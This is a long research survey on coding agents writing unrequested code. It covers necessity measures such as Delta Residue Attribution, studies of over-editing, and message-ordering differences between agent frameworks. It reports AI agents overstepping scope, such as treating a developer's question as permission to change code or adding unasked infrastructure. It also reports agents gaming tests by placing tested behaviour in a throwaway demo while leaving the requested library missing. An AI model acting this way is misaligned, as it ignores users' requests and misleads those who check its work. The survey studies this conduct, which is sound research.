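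Some additions to a specification have little effect. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks an LLM agent's actions against formal rules about their order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated written shop policies into such rules. The human-written rule for reading a customer's details requires the agent to have identified that customer first. The model's version added six conditions about changing, cancelling, returning and exchanging orders. Kamath and colleagues call such checks "extraneous" because the rules for other actions already cover them.

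In a test with ordinary customers, the model's full set of rules gave the same results as the human one, with full compliance and 42.11% of tasks completed within the policy. The form of the six conditions helps explain why they did no harm. Each applies only if the agent performs a certain action, such as cancelling an order, and the model joined them with "or", so the group is satisfied if any one of the six actions never takes place. If the model had joined them with "and", the conditions could have blocked legitimate requests.

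Additions can also enter during planning. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which a reviewing agent questions a coding agent's plan and a critic judges the objections. One task was to add an option to the part of Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, that writes tables in a certain text format. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the read function separately. The critic accepted the question, and the record shows that it led the coding agent to add a new read method. The resulting patch failed the hidden tests, while a simpler one from a single agent passed. The new method may not have caused the failure, because the larger patch also removed an existing setting.

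### Kinds of addition

The additions fall into six overlapping kinds.

| Kind | What the model adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra feature | A function, option or mode that nobody requested | An adjustable pass mark in the student class |
| Default or fallback | A value or action for when information is missing or a step fails | save writes to a local file when the database is offline |
| Swallowed error | Code that catches a failure and carries on without reporting it | save catches a database error and returns nothing |
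| Extra check | A test of an input, a permission or the program's state | save refuses callers without permission to write |
| Extra message | Communication with another component or a person | DiscoverUVs and its reply |
| New dependency | An outside library or service that the program now needs | save uses a downloaded library to retry failed writes |

Extra features include additions to a program's structure. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines an "overengineered" patch as one that introduces unneeded complexity compared with a reference solution. Its examples include new classes, settings for flexibility that nobody needs, wrappers around existing code and groundwork for future extensions. Some of these change nothing that a user can observe, so they add unneeded code but no behaviour.

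Fallbacks and swallowed errors are easy to confuse. If a save function fails to write to the database, writes the record to a local file instead and reports this to the caller, it has used a fallback. If it writes to the file but returns the usual confirmation, it has also swallowed the error. This breaks the specification, because the confirmation means that the record is in the database. Returning nothing is less misleading, but if the calling code ignores the result, the record will still be lost without anyone noticing.

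Extra checks are generally less dangerous, though a wrong one can reject valid requests. Such checks are common enough that *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, includes a prompt instructing agents to minimise abnormal defensive checks and error-catching blocks.

New dependencies can add behaviour that the model did not write, such as opening network connections or creating files. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes two observed developers who rejected dependencies that their agents tried to install. Both were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily review the generated code, but they closely watched the agents' decisions.

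## How much unrequested code models write

Unrequested code is harder to count than to find, because a longer program isn't necessarily excessive. An agent's fix may be twice as long as a developer's because it includes tests or handles a case the developer forgot. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) addressed this by removing pieces of agents' code one at a time and checking whether any test failed. Their study at Microsoft covers 7,660 successful runs by 18 models.

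### Delta Residue Attribution

The method, Delta Residue Attribution (DRA), starts with a run in which a coding agent changed an existing project and passed the tests for its task. The "delta" is the agent's patch, meaning all the changes it submitted. The "residue" is whatever the tests do not need. DRA has four steps:

1. The researchers replay the agent's recorded file edits on the original project, noting which step last changed each line. They discard a run if the result differs from the patch that the agent submitted.
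2. They split the patch into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new file is a single unit. They sort the units into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.
3. They revert one unit to its original lines, leave the rest of the patch in place and rerun the task's tests. The unit is needed if a test now fails and unneeded if they all pass.
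4. They trace each unneeded unit to the step that wrote it and label the purpose of that step, such as testing a hypothesis or writing the fix.

Whether code is needed therefore depends on a test oracle, the rule that decides whether a result is acceptable. Here the oracle is a set of tests, some of which check the requested change while others check that existing features still work. Let U be the set of units, S the project after the agent's changes, and S ⊖ u the same project with unit u reverted. Let O equal 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The necessity precision is

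NP = (1/|U|) Σ (1 − O(S ⊖ u))

where the sum runs over all units in U. This is the number of needed units divided by the number of all units.

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a save function that loses records while the database is offline, and it submits a patch with nine code units. Eight of them detect the lost connection, queue the record and try again later. The ninth removes spaces from the start and end of every customer's name. Reverting any of the eight makes a test fail, but reverting the ninth does not. The necessity precision is 8/9, or about 0.89, and about 11% of the units are unneeded. The trimming could still do harm, for instance if another program looks up customers by exact name.

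Unneeded code does not always add behaviour. Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a date-reading function that should return nothing for empty text but raises an error instead. In their hypothetical example, an agent submits four units: the fix, a check on the input's type, a debug logging line and a renamed variable. The test requires only the fix, so the necessity precision is 1/4. The type check may change how the function handles unusual inputs, but renaming the variable changes nothing a user could observe.

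### Longer patches, mostly because of tests

The study uses two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python tasks from real software projects, and the agents' successful runs produced 6,728 patches for analysis. The 113 tasks in DeepSWE are longer, ask for new features and cover five programming languages. They yielded 932 patches. All the main runs used GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, with models that included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

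On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers who originally solved the tasks. The ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code units alone. The models therefore wrote slightly less program code than the developers, but added a lot of test code. The 2.33 ratio also overstates the difference because it compares the models' complete patches, including tests, with only the developers' source changes. The benchmark stores the developers' tests separately.

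Goel and colleagues use "extra edits" to mean the unneeded units and all the agents' test edits, which they include because the benchmark ignores changes to its test files. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and the rest were comments and formatting. On DeepSWE, 58% were code.

Many of the added tests were useful. The researchers inserted 1,962 small artificial bugs into code that the agents had changed. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, including 102 that the benchmark's own tests missed. The benchmark's tests caught 77.1%, and the tests already in the same files caught 45.6%. However, the agents' tests caught 73.2% of the bugs in needed code but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code, so a bug in an addition is more likely to go unnoticed.

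The mean necessity precision for code was 0.887 on SWE-bench Verified, so about 11% of the code units in an average patch were unneeded. On DeepSWE it was 0.797, or about 20% unneeded. These averages give every patch equal weight, regardless of size. Pooling all the code units from SWE-bench Verified gives about 26% unneeded. The pooled figure is higher because more than half of the patches had just one code unit, which DRA automatically counts as needed.

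### What the unneeded code does

To test whether unneeded units affected behaviour, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the changed code with various inputs. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the unit, and on the developer's version. Of the 3,559 unneeded units tested, 89% changed behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to those in the issue. The rest included checks that duplicated others or never had any effect.

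The developer's version helps separate useful behaviour that the tests failed to check from changes that the developer did not make.

| Result of the comparison | Share of probed unneeded units |
|---|---|
| Developer's version behaves like the agent's full patch | 35.5% |
| Developer's version behaves like the patch without the unit | 44.6% |
| Developer's version behaves like neither | 4.7% |
| Different inputs give conflicting answers | 3.7% |
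| The unit makes no observed difference | 11.5% |

The units in the first row are not excess, since the developer independently wrote code with the same effect. The second row, where the agent changed something that the developer left alone, is the closest to added behaviour. It contains 1,586 units, roughly a tenth of all the code units that the agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. But the developer's version is only one solution to the issue, and the person who reported the issue might have welcomed some of the agents' changes.

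The probes depend on a language model choosing inputs that reveal a difference in behaviour. They revealed one in all 112 needed units that the researchers used as a control. When Claude Opus 5.5 chose the inputs for 388 units, the probes showed that 81% changed behaviour, compared with 89% when GPT-6.1 Sol chose them. The exact share is uncertain, but most unneeded code clearly changes behaviour.

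### How far the figure is an upper bound

Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded units as an upper bound on true excess, because the tests miss some behaviour that people want. Their best evidence is that, under the same tests, 33% of the 1,317 code units in the developers' own patches were unneeded, compared with 26% of the agents' units when pooled the same way. The averages per patch are 13.6% for developers and 11.3% for agents. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and three, all Gemini Flash models, left significantly more.

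A stricter oracle also counts a unit as needed if removing it would undo a behavioural change that the developer made too. Under this oracle, mean necessity precision rose to 0.925 for the agents and 0.970 for the developers, so the agents went from leading by 2.3 percentage points to trailing by 4.5.

The stricter oracle is better at recognising useful behaviour that the tests overlook, but it favours developers because it compares their patches with themselves. Any developer unit that changes behaviour in the probes will match the developer's version. Under this oracle, 84% of the developers' units previously classed as unneeded count as needed, compared with only 35% of the agents'. If every behavioural change counts as needed, agents again score slightly higher than developers, at 0.978 to 0.970, but that rule would also count sending an unrequested email as needed. The study therefore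 doesn't settle whether agents or developers write more unrequested code.

The way DRA divides a patch can also make the count too low. If a line that sends an email sits beside the line that writes the record, the two form one unit. The tests fail without that unit, so the email line counts as needed. An agent might instead define an email function in one place and call it in another. Removing only the definition would make the call fail, so the definition would count as needed even though the program would work if both were removed. The 11% figure is therefore an upper bound only with respect to gaps in the tests.

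Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by putting one or two small bugs in each of 400 working Python functions, so that the smallest fix was to undo those changes. In one case, only one line needed correcting, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks and code that resampled a curve. Both its version and the one-line fix passed all five tests. If the inserted lines formed a single block with the correction, DRA would have counted all of them as needed.

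Zhu and colleagues measure the excess as

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the faulty function, G the correct one and M the model's repair. The distance d counts the smallest number of code tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one function into the other, divided by the length of the longer function. The average excess was 0.195, equivalent to about a fifth of the function. Asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered it to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

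This measure has its own weakness, since rewriting a loop in a different style increases E even if the function behaves the same. When the researchers checked 100 repairs with a large excess, they found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the cases they could decide. The others were valid alternative fixes.

### Where unneeded code comes from

Little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging, such as print statements and abandoned experiments. Before the study, Goel and colleagues registered the hypothesis that debugging would account for at least 40% of unneeded edits. On SWE-bench Verified it accounted for 25.7%, and nearly all of those edits were tests. For code alone, only 154 of 3,987 unneeded units (3.9%) came from debugging steps.

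The agent added 83% of the unneeded code while writing its intended fix and 11% while revising that fix. DRA assigns a unit to the last step that changed it, so an experiment that the agent later rewrote as part of the fix counts towards the fix. Even so, the result suggests that models add most unneeded code deliberately, in the sense that they present it as part of the solution. This fits the idea that training rewards thoroughness, though the study did not examine training.

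The agent also wrote most of the unneeded code early. In 4,860 runs, it reached a point where all of its own tests passed, and in 3,035 of these it kept editing. Stopping at that point would have reduced the number of code units by only 2%.

The amount of unneeded code varied considerably between models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved similar shares of SWE-bench Verified tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left an average of 0.34 unneeded code units per task, while Gemini left 1.23. Across all the models, success and necessity precision were unrelated on this benchmark. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (the rank correlation between success and necessity precision was −0.59). This suggests that greater ability alone will not remove the problem, at least for larger features.

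The choice of coding tool made little difference. On the same tasks, three of the models had a mean necessity precision of 0.926 in Claude Code and 0.923 in Copilot CLI. The two tools give a model different standing instructions, but the researchers did not vary those instructions separately, so directly asking a model to add less could still have an effect.

### Removing it afterwards

Goel and colleagues also tested ways to clean up a finished patch without the benchmark's hidden tests, which a developer would not have. In a self-audit, a model received the issue and the patch, usually one it had written, and had to justify each change or drop it. In pruning, a script reverted the patch one unit at a time and kept each reversion if the available tests still passed. The researchers then judged the removals by their stricter oracle.

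| Method | Removed units that were unneeded | Unneeded units that the method removed | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

The self-audit covered 6,345 patches, but pruning was possible for only 2,495 because the other runs had no suitable test command or failed an initial check. The rows therefore do not compare the methods on the same patches.

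Pruning found about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of these mistakes involved behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the project's covered. A pruning script can't distinguish an untested requirement from an unrequested feature, because the tests still pass when either is removed.

The models were more selective. Of the units that the task tests did not need, they dropped 40.5% of those that changed behaviour the developer had left alone, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's behaviour. Models can therefore recognise some of their own additions when asked, although they kept most of them. Removing a unit only when both the audit and the tests allowed it kept 98.3% of patches working but found only 27.1% of the unneeded code.

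Nobody has yet checked these classifications against human judgment. The researchers prepared 80 units for people to label, but left the labelling for later work. As a partial check, they looked at whether unneeded units lay outside every function that the developer had changed. DRA predicted this considerably better than unit size did, but only 43% of the units it flagged lay outside those functions. The study also covers only patches that passed their tests, and a project's maintainers might not accept all of these.

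### Why longer patches are longer

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, examined successful SWE-bench Verified patches that were longer than the developer's, after removing tests, new files and anything not written in Python. They asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain the extra length using five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Share of the longer patches |
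|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | The same fix in more code | About 60% |
| Scope creep | Unrequested features, unrelated changes or reformatting | 50–65% |
| Overly defensive code | Checks and error handling that the developer left out | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | Unneeded comments and explanations | 20–30% |
| Overengineering | Unneeded classes, options or layers | About 10% |

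A patch could belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. They also cover only the longer patches, so a figure of 60% for verbose implementation is a share of those patches, not of all patches. It can't be compared with the 11% from DRA, which is a share of code units.

The categories mix additions that change behaviour with others that do not. Verbose code may do the same thing as a shorter version, and "scope creep" can mean a new feature or a change in quotation marks. The judges also had instructions to assume that the developer's patch was minimal and optimal, and to choose at least one category, so they could not answer that the agent had handled a case the developer missed.

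Wang and colleagues separately asked the same two models to look for differences in behaviour between each successful patch and the developer's version. Both models reported at least one difference in 57% of patches. About 20% left out something the developer's version did, and more than 10% included unrelated changes. Most of the differences were therefore in how the program did the requested work, which a user may notice but would not necessarily call an addition.

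### What developers object to

Benchmarks have no users to object to an agent's work, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real coding-agent sessions published by the developers of 1,639 software projects. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to search for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

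The researchers classified 10.2% of the episodes as "self-initiated overreach", meaning the agent went beyond the stated scope. In one common pattern, a developer asked a question and the agent took it as permission to change the code. In another, the agent responded to a narrow request by adding infrastructure or changing the program's architecture. The agent had also misread the developer's intention in 39.3% of the overreach episodes.

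The 10.2% is a share of complaints, not a rate per session or per edit. It represents about 1,640 episodes, some of which may come from the same session. Tang and colleagues could see only objections that developers typed into the conversation, so the figure leaves out extra functions that developers deleted without comment or never noticed. The researchers also counted some additions under other categories. For example, when a developer had asked for a minimal script and the agent added checks for data that was already valid, they classified this as breaking an explicit constraint, the largest category at 38.3%.

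Between February 2025 and April 2026, overreach fell as a share of complaints, and total complaints per developer message also fell. Better models may explain this, but so may changes in who used the agents and for what. Developers might also have grown used to extra code and stopped objecting.

### Programs built from a specification

All the rates so far concern work on existing code, where the original version shows what the agent changed. GPT-4 instead built the vehicle-fleet program from a design. The recent benchmark closest to that task is *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which is built from 61 Python projects. Each task gives the model a written description and UML diagrams of the packages and classes, and the model must generate the whole project. The six models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the best passed only 19.39% of tests on average, so the benchmark's results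 are now mostly of historical interest.

Li and colleagues found both unnecessary and missing features. One description was of a tool to audit the text and metadata in a database. The generated program could create and delete collections and clean up stray identifiers, but it could not perform the audit. This failure is more serious than the fleet program's two extra messages.

Another example shows how difficult it is to count additions in a whole program. The design called for a function, directory_to_markdown, that the model did not write. Instead, the model wrote three functions that were not in the design, including generate_markdown_structure and write_markdown_file. The researchers call these redundant modules. But judging by their names, the two named here may together do much of the missing function's job. If so, the model changed the program's structure more than its behaviour.

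The study gives no rate for such additions. Its reviewers scored each generated project from 0 to 4 for how well its features matched the original requirements, but the score does not separate extra features from missing ones.

*SlopCodeBench* also starts from an empty folder. Agents build 36 programs from descriptions of how the programs should behave, then extend their own code over a total of 196 stages. Their code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 human-written projects, with verbosity measured as the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. This measure can't detect an unrequested feature written concisely, such as one line that sends an email, and it counts repetitive code even when that code does required work.

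Tests can also be misleading about whole programs in the opposite direction. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to deliver a software library. Without access to the tests, they built too little of it. When they had access, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. DRA would count an unused library as unneeded, because deleting it would make no test fail, even though the library is what the user asked for.

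None of these studies measures how often a model adds behaviour to a complete program generated from a specification. They also leave out unrequested actions on the user's machine, such as the deletions that Qu and colleagues recorded. DRA would need changes before it could measure added behaviour in complete programs, because it treats every new file as one unit. If GPT-4 put each agent class of the fleet program in its own file, reverting the mission-control file would stop the simulation, so DRA would count the whole file as needed, including the DiscoverUVs request.

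## Why the same agents run differently in JADE and PADE

The Java and Python versions of the fleet program sent the same messages, including the added DiscoverUVs exchange, but at different times. Sadik and colleagues reported in their preprint that interactions between mission control and the vehicles were timed differently in JADE and PADE, "most probably" because the vehicles' state machines differed. In the preprint's conclusion, they also mentioned "minor sequence variations" between the two versions, but did not specify which messages came in a different order. In the extended paper, they repeated the remark about timing and dropped the one about sequence.

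Their explanation is plausible, because a vehicle that is charging or still configuring itself will respond later than an idle one. The effect of such states can be large in an older simulation from *Multi-Robot System Architecture Design in SysML and BPMN*, first published in 2021. Sadik and Goerick (2024) ran three robots in JADE for 30 minutes, with much the same registered and controlled states as the later fleet. Every minute the program unregistered one robot at random and registered another. The robots were registered for 20, 17 and 22 of the 30 minutes. A plan needed at least two available robots, so the same request could succeed in one run and fail in the next, even in the same framework.

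The fleet comparison cannot confirm the explanation, however, because the framework, the programming language and the generated code all changed at once. Sadik and colleagues report no repeated runs and no log of the vehicles' states. They took the difference in timing as a sign that the state machines imitate real vehicles well, but a difference in scheduling could also produce it. It is also unclear which interactions they meant, since mission control never exchanges messages directly with the vehicles in the design.

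### How each framework runs an agent

JADE gives each agent its own thread, a sequence of instructions that the computer can run alongside others. The agent's work consists of tasks called behaviours. According to the JADE programmer's guide, a scheduler runs an agent's behaviours in turn and never interrupts one, so the next behaviour starts only when the current one returns. A slow behaviour therefore delays the agent's other behaviours, while other agents keep running. JADE's current reference pages describe the same model.

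PADE relies on Twisted, a Python networking library built around an event loop. Twisted's *Reactor Overview* describes the loop as waiting for an event, such as an arriving message, and then calling the function that handles it. Twisted's guide to threads explains that all of these functions run in a single thread. A PADE script can start several agents in one process, where they take turns in that thread. Developers can also launch agents in separate processes, which the operating system schedules independently. Sadik and colleagues do not say which arrangement they used.

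Suppose each vehicle simulates its task by sleeping for two seconds and then reports. In JADE, the three vehicles sleep in separate threads, so they all finish after about two seconds. In PADE, with every agent in one process, the first vehicle's sleep blocks the whole event loop. The second vehicle can't start until the first has finished, so the third finishes after about six seconds. If the manager allows five seconds for the reports, only the JADE version meets the limit, even though both versions contain the same instructions in the same order.

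A programmer who knows Twisted would avoid this by setting a timer instead of sleeping, or by moving the slow work to another thread. With timers, the PADE vehicles would also finish after about two seconds. The difference therefore comes from the framework and the code together, and a language model that translates a Java program line by line could easily introduce it.

The frameworks also handle incoming messages differently. JADE puts them in a private queue for each agent. The agent can take the oldest message or request one that matches a pattern, such as a report from the air vehicle, and leave the others in the queue. A JADE manager can therefore process the reports in a fixed order, whatever order they arrive in. In PADE, an arriving message triggers the agent's handlers, and filters determine which handler acts on it. *Python Agent DEvelopment framework*, the introduction to PADE's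 documentation, lists such filters among the main features. A PADE program that needs a message later has to store it. The JADE and PADE versions can thus receive messages in the same order but act on them in different orders.

Timeouts can also make the agents run differently. JADE's blockingReceive method waits up to a given number of milliseconds for a message and returns nothing if none arrives. All of the agent's behaviours stop while it waits. The block method pauses only one behaviour, but that behaviour wakes when any message arrives, including one unrelated to the reply it needs. If the code treats every wake-up without the expected reply as a timeout, an unrelated message will make it give up early. The bug appears only in runs where such a message arrives.

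PADE programs can use timed behaviours, which repeat an action at a set interval. The example in PADE's *Timed Agents* prints a greeting every second. Twisted runs these timers on the same thread as everything else in its event loop, so a vehicle agent that sleeps would delay the manager's timeout as well as the other vehicles.

A late reply causes a different problem in JADE. If a performance report arrives after the manager has stopped waiting for it, the report stays in the queue. On the next mission, the manager may request a report from that vehicle and receive the old one. The messages would look normal, but the fleet's performance score would be wrong. A mission identifier in each report would let the manager discard the old one, but the performance schemas that Sadik and colleagues describe list only a performance identifier and a metric.

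Even recording a run can affect its timing. According to the project page for PADE 3.0, which is newer than the fleet study, the framework's message recorder writes to disk and can slow very large simulations.

### Fifteen acceptable orders

The two versions can both be correct even if they send messages in different orders. Suppose the specification requires the manager to send tasks t₁, t₂ and t₃ in that order, and each vehicle to send its report after receiving its own task. The specification sets no order among the reports r₁, r₂ and r₃.

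One can count the permitted orders by starting with the last task. Report r₃ has to follow t₃, which gives one arrangement, t₃ r₃. Task t₂ goes in front of this pair, and r₂ can then go in any of three places: before t₃, between t₃ and r₃, or after r₃. Task t₁ goes in front of those four events, which leaves five places for r₁. The total is

1 × 3 × 5 = 15

These orders include t₁ t₂ t₃ r₁ r₂ r₃ and t₁ r₁ t₂ t₃ r₃ r₂. In the second, the first vehicle finishes before the manager sends the second task. If JADE produced the first order and PADE the second, the runs would differ, but both would conform to the specification. With n vehicles there are 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1) possible orders, so eight vehicles allow 2,027,025.

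The framework can restrict which of these orders occur. If the manager sends all three tasks from one function and all the agents share a PADE process, no vehicle can act until that function returns. All the tasks then come before all the reports, and the reports can arrive in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. In JADE, the first vehicle can report from its own thread while the manager is still sending, so all 15 orders are possible. Code that depends on every task being sent before the first report arrives would pass repeated tests in that PADE arrangement but could still fail in JADE.

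The activity diagram may be stricter than this example. In it, the manager assigns the tasks and then waits for the vehicles to complete them. If this means the manager must send every task before any vehicle reports, the other nine orders violate the diagram. A tester has to settle what the diagram requires before calling a changed order a fault.

A single run on each framework is therefore weak evidence of whether the two versions are equivalent. If both produced all 15 orders equally often, they would be equivalent, but two runs would match only once in 15 attempts. A match is also weak evidence, because if one version goes wrong in 5% of its runs, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. It takes 59 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Real schedulers favour some orders heavily, so rare ones may need far more runs.

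Simulation can let developers control the order in which agents run. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly take in information, choose a plan and act. In a real deployment, the operating system decides which of these agents advances next, and the order can vary from run to run. A simulator controls both the order and the passage of time, so a developer can repeat a failed run exactly. The researchers connected the agent programming framework JaKtA to the simulator Alchemist so that the same agent code could run in simulation and in a real deployment.

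Results still depend on whether the simulator treats a whole pass through an agent's loop as one event or each phase as a separate event. If the whole pass is one event, nothing can happen between when an agent takes in information and when it acts, so a vehicle could never drop out in that interval. Baiardi and colleagues tested a group of simulated drones at different levels of detail and found that this choice can produce misleading results. For the fleet program, a tester could use a simulator to hold the vehicles' states and task times constant and vary only the schedule. That would test the explanation Sadik and colleagues proposed, which their comparison could not do.

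### What a deviation suggests about its origin

A deviation is any difference between a run and its specification, or between runs of two implementations of the same specification. The kind of deviation is a first clue to where the cause is.

| Deviation | Example in the fleet program | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Added message | Mission control sends DiscoverUVs | The model that wrote the code, then any gap in the specification that it may have filled |
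| Missing message | The manager never receives a vehicle's report | The code that sends or requests the message, then timeouts and the recording tool |
| Changed order | The water vehicle reports before the air vehicle | The specification, which may allow both orders, then the framework's scheduler |
| Changed timing | Reports arrive after six seconds instead of two | The framework and how the code uses it, then the vehicles' states and the load on the computer |
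| Changed state or data | The messages match but a performance score differs | The code, then random inputs and late messages |

Each of these starting points has exceptions. For instance, frameworks send their own messages. JADE registers every new agent with a management agent, which then notifies the platform's monitoring tools. A recorder that captures this traffic may show messages that neither the specification nor the model included. The record can also omit a message that the program sent. PADE 3.0 logs messages only while its recorder is active. In JADE, a message sent to a topic has no effect if no agent has registered an interest in that topic, and the sender receives no failure notice.

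One kind of deviation can also cause another. In the sleeping-vehicle example, a change in timing leads to a missing report once the manager stops waiting. The manager might then send a fleet score based on incomplete data, which changes the content of a later message. Someone who looked only at the score would probably suspect the arithmetic, so it helps to trace a run back to its earliest deviation.

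Repeated runs narrow the search further. If a message appears in every run of both versions, as DiscoverUVs apparently did, the model or the specification is a more likely cause than the scheduler. If a deviation appears in every run of only one version, the cause could be that version's code or its framework. A short handwritten program for the same framework can help show which, because the deviation should appear there too if the framework alone is responsible. If a deviation appears in only some runs of one version, the most likely causes are scheduling, random inputs and outside delays.

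This method does not explain the timing difference in the fleet study, which could come from the vehicles' states, the frameworks, differences between the Java and Python code, or ordinary variation between runs.

### Runs that the specification implies

Some unspecified runs occur because each agent can see only part of what happens. Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis studied this problem in *Realizability and Verification of MSC Graphs*, using message sequence charts, which resemble UML sequence diagrams. They call a specification realizable if some distributed implementation produces exactly the behaviours it describes. If a specification isn't realizable, any set of agents that can produce all of its runs can also produce others, called implied scenarios.

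Suppose an air vehicle and a water vehicle have to search two areas, north and south. Each vehicle announces its choice to its own control station, and the vehicles do not communicate with each other. The designer draws two acceptable runs, one for each way of dividing the work, and wants both to be possible.

| Run | Air vehicle tells station A | Water vehicle tells station B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
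| 1 | North | South | Specified |
| 2 | South | North | Specified |
| 3 | North | North | Implied |
| 4 | South | South | Implied |

Each vehicle must be able to choose north, because the air vehicle does so in run 1 and the water vehicle does so in run 2. Neither can tell what the other has chosen, so both could choose north and leave the south unsearched.

More generally, let S be the set of specified traces, and let t|p be the part of trace t that agent p takes part in. A trace t outside S is implied if, for every agent p, there is some trace s in S with

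t|p = s|p

In run 3, the air vehicle and station A see exactly what they would in run 1, while the water vehicle and station B see what they would in run 2. Each agent's record looks acceptable on its own, but the combination is not.

On a closed reading, therefore, no program can fully satisfy the designer's specification, whether a person or a language model writes the code. If the air vehicle always chooses north and the water vehicle always chooses south, the program produces only acceptable runs but can never produce run 2. If the vehicles choose freely, both required runs are possible, but so are the two unwanted ones. In the earlier notation, R and P each contain runs 1 and 2, and no set T of traces that these agents can produce satisfies both R ⊆ T and T ⊆ P.

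The designer can fix this by giving the agents more information. For example, the air vehicle could tell the water vehicle its choice, or both could follow a rule based on a shared clock. A language model might well add such a message, and reviewers who saw it only as an unrequested addition would miss the design flaw that made it necessary. The DiscoverUVs exchange is a weaker example because mission control could have managed without it. An implied run may also be harmless. If searching one area twice is acceptable, the designer only has to add runs 3 and 4 to the specification.

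Software can find some of these runs before anyone writes the program. *Inference of Message Sequence Charts*, by Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis, presents a method that checks whether a set of charts is realizable. If it is, the method generates a state machine for each agent. If not, it shows the designer the implied charts. The fleet study reports no such check.

Implied runs are also easy to miss in testing. Testers of a distributed system often replace some of its components with test programs and compare what those programs observe with the specification. Bhateja and Mukund point out that these local observations can combine into implied scenarios. In the search example, a tester who checked each station's log separately would accept run 3, because "north" is a valid message at both stations. Bhateja and Mukund also note that no algorithm can determine whether any given regular specification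 has this problem, even if the tester observes all but one of the components at a time. Regular specifications include many designs with loops. They propose attaching tags to the messages so that the separate records carry more information about the whole run.

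## One specification on several LLM agent frameworks

JADE and PADE control when an agent's code runs and how messages reach it. A framework for LLM agents also assembles much of each model's prompt, passes the results of tool calls back to the model, helps determine which agent acts next, and ends the run. A run can therefore include behaviour that is in neither the specification nor the code written for it.

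### What the framework decides

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compares several frameworks on the same small task. Four agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, had to plan a four-day trip from Boston to New York for $500, using a web search and a calculator. In LangGraph, the developer draws the steps as a graph and the program follows it. In CrewAI, the developer gives each agent a role, and a planning agent delegates work while the program runs. The LangGraph version made four calls to the model and sent it 138 tokens, while the CrewAI version made seven calls and sent 2,677 tokens.

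CrewAI makes the extra model calls because it returns each tool result to the agent that requested it, which takes another call, while the LangGraph version ran its tools as fixed steps between agents. Each extra call is another chance for the model to do something unplanned, such as starting a second search. The researchers also could not retrieve the prompts that CrewAI uses for delegation, so a developer investigating an odd decision may be unable to see all the text that led to it.

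A fixed step guarantees that the tool runs. When Orogat and colleagues let a LangGraph agent choose whether to call the tool and described it as optional in the instructions, GPT-4o mini never used it and produced no valid plan. When the instructions described it as the way to get prices, the model used it. One sentence in a prompt can therefore determine whether a program performs a required search.

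Some frameworks also retry failed steps, and some fail to stop. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (Rasheed, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 frameworks on three sets of reasoning questions. Camel had not finished one set after 11 days because the text it sent to the model kept growing. Upsonic cost $1,434 in a day, partly because it retried whenever it failed to extract an answer. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified developers' discussions from agent projects and attributed more than 21% of the failures to problems with task termination.

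When an agent only answers questions, a retry mostly just adds cost. If the agent also takes actions, a retry can repeat them. For example, an agent that saves a record, sends an email and then returns a badly formatted confirmation might send the email again on the second attempt, even though its instructions specify only one email.

### The same description on four frameworks

Amini, Benajiba and colleagues (2025) compared frameworks in *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* without having a language model write new code for each one, unlike the Honda researchers. Agent Spec is a format developed at Oracle for describing LLM agents. Each description is a file that contains no executable code. The file lists the agent's model, instructions and tools, with the inputs and outputs of each tool. It can also contain a flow, which sets out steps and the connections between them.

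A program called an adapter reads the file and builds the equivalent agent in a particular framework. An adapter applies fixed rules, like the older translators from UML to code, so differences between the resulting runs cannot come from a model having written different code.

The researchers ran the same descriptions on LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and WayFlow, Oracle's own framework, which reads Agent Spec files directly. The agents alternated between reasoning and calling tools. They worked on three benchmarks:

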